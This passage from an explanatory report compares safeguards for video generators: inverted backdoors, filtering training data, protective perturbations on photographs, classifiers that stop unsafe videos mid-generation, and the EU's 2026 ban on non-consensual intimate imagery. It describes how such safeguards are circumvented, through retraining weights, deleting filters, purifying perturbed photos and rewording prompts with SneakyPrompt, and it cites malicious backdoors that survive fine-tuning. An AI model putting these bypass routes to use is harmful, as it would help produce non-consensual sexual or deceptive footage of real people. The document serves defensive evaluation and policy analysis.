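GIFT may be less prone to this problem because it does not train the model against a particular attacker. But it still depends on a particular set of harmful pictures, and Abdalla and colleagues tested it against fewer kinds of change. BECON also has a narrow scope, since it simulates a single step from the published weights and an attacker might do more. Both methods need the same kind of independent evaluation before a developer can rely on them.

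### Backdoors that survive later training

There is some evidence that trained-in behaviour can be hard to remove from a video generator. *BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) planted malicious backdoors that still worked more than 80% of the time after further training on clean data. If an inverted backdoor such as PoseGuard lasted as well, it would be much more durable than the immunization results suggest.

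Clean training data is unlikely to contain the trigger for a malicious backdoor, but a user who gets a black frame from PoseGuard knows which pose caused it and can choose training data accordingly. A safeguard that survives training on clean data therefore might not survive a user who is trying to remove it.

PersGuard is designed for image generators, but it is a closer comparison because its users fine-tune the model on photographs of the person it protects. It has much the same weakness against unfamiliar wording that Li and colleagues found in immunization.

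A useful test for a video generator would measure how much data and computing time a user needs to bring back the blocked content at reasonable quality. It should cover several training methods, including ones the developer did not prepare for. The developer could then compare that effort with the effort of using an older, unprotected model.

### Leaving unsafe material out of pretraining

Erasure and inverted backdoors start with a model that may already be able to produce the unwanted content. A company that trains a new generator can instead remove that content from the training data. Anyone who later wants the model to produce it would then have to teach the model a new ability rather than restore a suppressed one.

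People who retrain a released model may not need long to teach it content that was left out of its training data, if that content is narrow. Zheng and Yeh's experiments with new objects show that an image generator can learn to draw a particular car or chair from a handful of photographs. Leaving one politician out of the training data would therefore give that person little protection. A whole category such as nudity is probably harder to teach, especially in video, where the model also has to learn how bodies move, though pictures of swimwear, sculpture and medical subjects might still supply part of what it needs.

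The company also has to find the unsafe material among millions of clips. If a collection contains a million unsafe clips and a filter misses 1% of them, 10,000 remain. A stricter filter would miss fewer but discard more harmless video, such as wrestling or breastfeeding, which would make the model worse at generating those scenes.

Filtering also cannot prevent harm that comes from combining ordinary things, such as two rival politicians and a hug. A pose-driven generator trained on no examples of an offensive salute may still produce one, because the user supplies the arm position and the model can draw people with raised arms.

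A company could filter its data and then immunize the model against learning the content it removed. Zheng and Yeh tested this second step on a small scale in their experiments with new objects. IMMA's weak results against DreamBooth suggest that current methods would add only limited protection.

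## Protections outside the weights and what developers release

Only a developer can build a safeguard into a model before release, and the people who may appear in fake videos usually have no say in whether that happens. Other protections rely on different people. Someone can alter a photograph before publishing it, a company can stop its generator partway through an unsafe video, and a legislator can hold providers responsible for what their systems produce.

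| Protection | Whom it protects | Who must act | Who can remove or avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-weight safeguard | Anyone harmed by the content it covers | The developer, before release | Users who retrain or edit the weights, or find an unprotected model |
| Detector on a hosted service | Anyone harmed by the content it covers | The company running the service | The company, or users who find inputs it misses |
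| Detector supplied with open weights | The same people, while users leave it on | The developer and every user | Anyone who runs the model |
| Altered photograph | The person in the photograph | That person, before publishing it | Anyone who cleans the picture or has an unaltered copy |
| Legal ban | People harmed by the content it covers | Providers and the authorities | People the authorities cannot reach |

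### Altering a photograph before publication

Zhou and colleagues designed Dormant for people who worry that someone will animate their photograph with pose skeletons. It adds a faint pattern $\delta$ to the photograph $x$. No colour value may change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 stays between 104 and 136. Within that limit, the program searches for the pattern that most changes what a generator extracts from the picture:

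$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le16/255}\;\sum_k w_k\lVert F_k(x+\delta)-F_k(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Each $F_k$ is a network that takes the photograph as input, and $w_k$ is its weight in the search. The networks are the encoder that produces the latent, CLIP's image encoder and three versions of ReferenceNet. Another term uses an animation simulated with Moore Threads' generator and pushes its frames away from the photograph and from each other. The owner cannot know which movements an attacker will choose, so the simulation repeats the pose in the photograph for five frames. The program also blurs, compresses or resizes the picture at random during the search, to help the pattern survive ordinary handling.

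The researchers tested the pattern against eight animation methods, using ten TikTok-style dance videos. The pattern is meant to raise FVD, and the average rose from 382 to 1,213. The three ReferenceNets came from three of the eight methods, which made those three easier to disrupt. But FVD also rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3.7 on the other five, so the pattern transferred well between systems of that period.

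An attacker can try to remove the protective pattern from the photograph first. Purification programs typically add a little noise, then use a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the pattern. The table shows the results for Animate Anyone.

| Photograph | FVD | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 363 | 0.741 | 0.282 |
| Protected | 1,364 | 0.374 | 0.639 |
| Protected, then cleaned with Impress | 1,386 | 0.341 | 0.628 |
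| Protected, then cleaned with DiffPure | 491 | 0.712 | 0.337 |
| Protected, then cleaned with GrIDPure | 466 | 0.670 | 0.338 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that videos made from cleaned photographs are too poor for direct malicious use, but GrIDPure undid about 90% of the damage as measured by FVD. Their stronger argument is that GrIDPure failed to restore the details of the face, since a video with the wrong face does less harm to the person in the photograph. The table includes no direct test of this. Combining several protected pictures of the same person also weakened the protection, lowering FVD to 729.

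Dormant also reduced output quality on six commercial services, four for video and two for images, after the researchers doubled the permitted change to 32. Its effect was weaker on Runway's Gen-2 and Gen-3, where the videos stayed realistic but the face no longer matched the photograph. That may be enough to protect the person if friends and colleagues no longer recognise the face.

### Photographs animated with a text prompt

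A text prompt can animate a photograph without a pose skeleton. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) protects photographs against this by changing their colours more than their brightness, because people notice colour changes less. It also alters coarse patterns, which are harder to remove than fine noise.

The search for the pattern has two main aims inside the generator. One is to make the features in the last three layers resemble those in the third layer, which contain almost no information about what the picture shows. The other is to make the features at each layer resemble those for an unrelated picture. Both should leave the generator with less useful information for drawing the later frames.

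They tested the method on 1,000 people from a collection of celebrity videos. Face similarity measures how closely the generated face matches the one in the photograph. Lower scores in both columns mean stronger protection.

| Generator | Face similarity, original → protected | Video quality, original → protected |
|---|---|---|
| DynamiCrafter | 0.528 → 0.151 | 0.794 → 0.047 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.721 → 0.448 | 0.802 → 0.532 |
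| Open-Sora 1.2 | 0.598 → 0.461 | 0.782 → 0.554 |

The protection ruined videos from DynamiCrafter, which has the older design based on an image generator, but it was much weaker on the two transformers. From a protected photograph, CogVideoX produced a face almost as similar to the real one as DynamiCrafter did from an unprotected photograph. Vu and colleagues' method still did better than the four earlier methods they compared it with on all three generators, so the results are probably weak because the newer models are hard to disturb.

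The owner of a photograph also has to guess which generator an attacker will use. A pattern made for CogVideoX worked about as well on Open-Sora as one made for Open-Sora itself. On DynamiCrafter, the CogVideoX pattern lowered face similarity only to 0.294, and video quality remained at 0.491. Saving the picture as a JPEG hardly affected the protection, which is useful because many websites compress uploads.

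A newer method, *Anti-Prompt* (2026), weakens the influence of the text while the generator removes noise. It has one version for models that process text and video together and another for models with separate cross-attention layers.

These protections require a powerful graphics card or a service that has one. Vu and colleagues used a card with 40 GB of memory and criticise Dormant for needing one with 80 GB. The pattern also has to work against future generators, because the owner cannot update a photograph that other people have already copied. By contrast, a developer could use PoseGuard to block a pose for everybody's photographs, but only in the developer's own model.

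### Stopping a video before it is finished

A company that runs its own generator can check a video while it is still forming. Pang and colleagues call their version the Latent Variable Defense. At any denoising step, the network's noise prediction is enough to estimate the clean latent:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

The program decodes this estimate into a rough video, and a classifier votes on whether it is unsafe. Estimates from different steps look different, so each step has its own classifier. If $s_i$ is 1 for an unsafe vote and 0 for a safe one, the program rejects the video when

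$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\ge qn$$

With $n=20$ steps and a threshold of $q=0.6$, a rejection requires 12 votes. The generators in the experiments used 50 steps, and the researchers trained 250 classifiers for each generator, one for each combination of step and category of unsafe content.

| Generator | Accuracy after 3 steps | Accuracy after 20 steps | Time for 3 steps | Time for 20 steps | Time for all 50 steps |
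|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 90% | 99% | 5 s | 34 s | 85 s |
| AnimateDiff | 91% | 92% | 2 s | 11 s | 27 s |
| VideoCrafter | 84% | 91% | 2 s | 23 s | 57 s |

Pang and colleagues advertise the accuracy in the third column and a tenfold reduction in computation, but no single setting achieved both. Stopping after 20 steps cuts generation time by about 60%, while stopping after three cuts it by more than 90% but leads to more mistakes. The times also appear to cover only the generator, so decoding the estimates and running the classifiers would reduce the saving.

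The defence saves computation only on the videos it stops. Half the test videos were unsafe, probably a far higher share than most services receive. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests to MagicTime are unsafe. After three steps, the defence would catch about nine of them but also stop 99 harmless videos, because it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless videos in the test. After 20 steps, it would catch almost all ten and stop about 20 harmless ones. A company with mostly ordinary customers would therefore want the 20-step setting and would save little computation overall.

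After 20 steps, the classifiers were 96% to 99% accurate on adversarial prompts from SneakyPrompt, an attack that rewords requests to get past safety filters. This is encouraging, but those prompts weren't designed to fool classifiers that monitor denoising. The classifiers also worked on videos generated from unsafe pictures, although they were trained only on videos generated from text. With the same setting, they caught 97% of unsafe videos from VideoCrafter and 87% from AnimateDiff.

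All three generators are from 2024 or earlier, and a company would have to train new classifiers for a current generator. The defence suits a hosted service, where customers cannot switch it off.

### What reaches users of open-weight models

Tests of models as released suggest that few have strong protection in the weights. Given prompts meant to produce nudity, the unmodified HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX and Wan2.1 showed it in most frames. If the developers filtered their training data, they left in enough nudity for the models to learn it. Newer models do not seem safer, judging by how often LTX-2 complied in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

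A company that hosts its model, as OpenAI does with Sora 2, can also close the account of someone who misuses it. The developer of an open-weight model can forbid misuse in the licence but cannot cut off a user who ignores the terms.

There is some evidence that people use such tools for sexual imagery. In 2024, Pang and colleagues found a significant number of sexual and violent videos on Civitai. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, cited the widespread use of systems that produce intimate images and videos without consent. Its reasons for a new ban describe this material as a form of sexual violence, particularly against women, and mention "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. They include no figures and do not separate open video models from image apps or hosted services, so the share of the harm that comes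 from open video models is unclear.

### The EU ban on intimate imagery and child abuse material

The two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a guide by the law firm Abreu Advogados. One covers AI systems that, without explicit consent, generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or showing that person in sexually explicit activity. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law allows it, for example in criminal investigations.

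A provider may not place a system on the EU market if producing such material is its intended purpose. The ban can also apply to a general video generator, but only if it meets both of these conditions:

- producing the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require significant technical modification of the system;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

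The European Parliament and Council leave the choice of technique open, and their examples include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. They consider safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also account for foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification.

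That last condition could matter a great deal for open-weight models. Deleting a filter takes a one-line code change, which is hard to call a significant modification. Retraining a model to restore content that its developer removed looks much more like one. On this reading, a removable filter may not be enough for an open-weight release, and an in-weight safeguard could help a provider comply. The regulation does not specify whether intermediate changes, such as replacing a text encoder or loading an adapter that somebody else trained, count as significant.

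It is also uncertain whether current in-weight safeguards would be good enough. FADE left nudity in 19% of frames on one set of prompts, which is too much to call reliable prevention. The legal ban on intimate material is narrower than that test because it covers identifiable people, not nudity in general. The most relevant experiment would start from a real person's photograph, with their consent, and measure how often the generator shows them nude. Most erasure experiments used only text prompts.

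A hosted service can more easily meet the duty to correct misuse, because it can change its system for every customer at once. For other providers, the regulation takes the form of release into account and names open-source releases as an example. A developer could publish corrected weights, but people could keep using the old ones. It is also unclear whether the ban, which applies to AI systems, covers developers who publish only a model's weights. Weights released with a program that runs them look more like a complete system than weights alone do.

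The ban also applies to deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use a system other than for purely personal purposes. They may not use any system to produce the prohibited material, even one that its provider released lawfully, but accidental output does not breach the ban. The two prohibitions do not cover gore, offensive gestures or false footage of politicians unless these also involve the prohibited sexual material, so they would add no protection against most of PoseGuard's categories.

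EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that EU legislators rushed the ban and should have used the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. A slower review might have clarified what counts as a significant technical modification before developers had to decide what to release.
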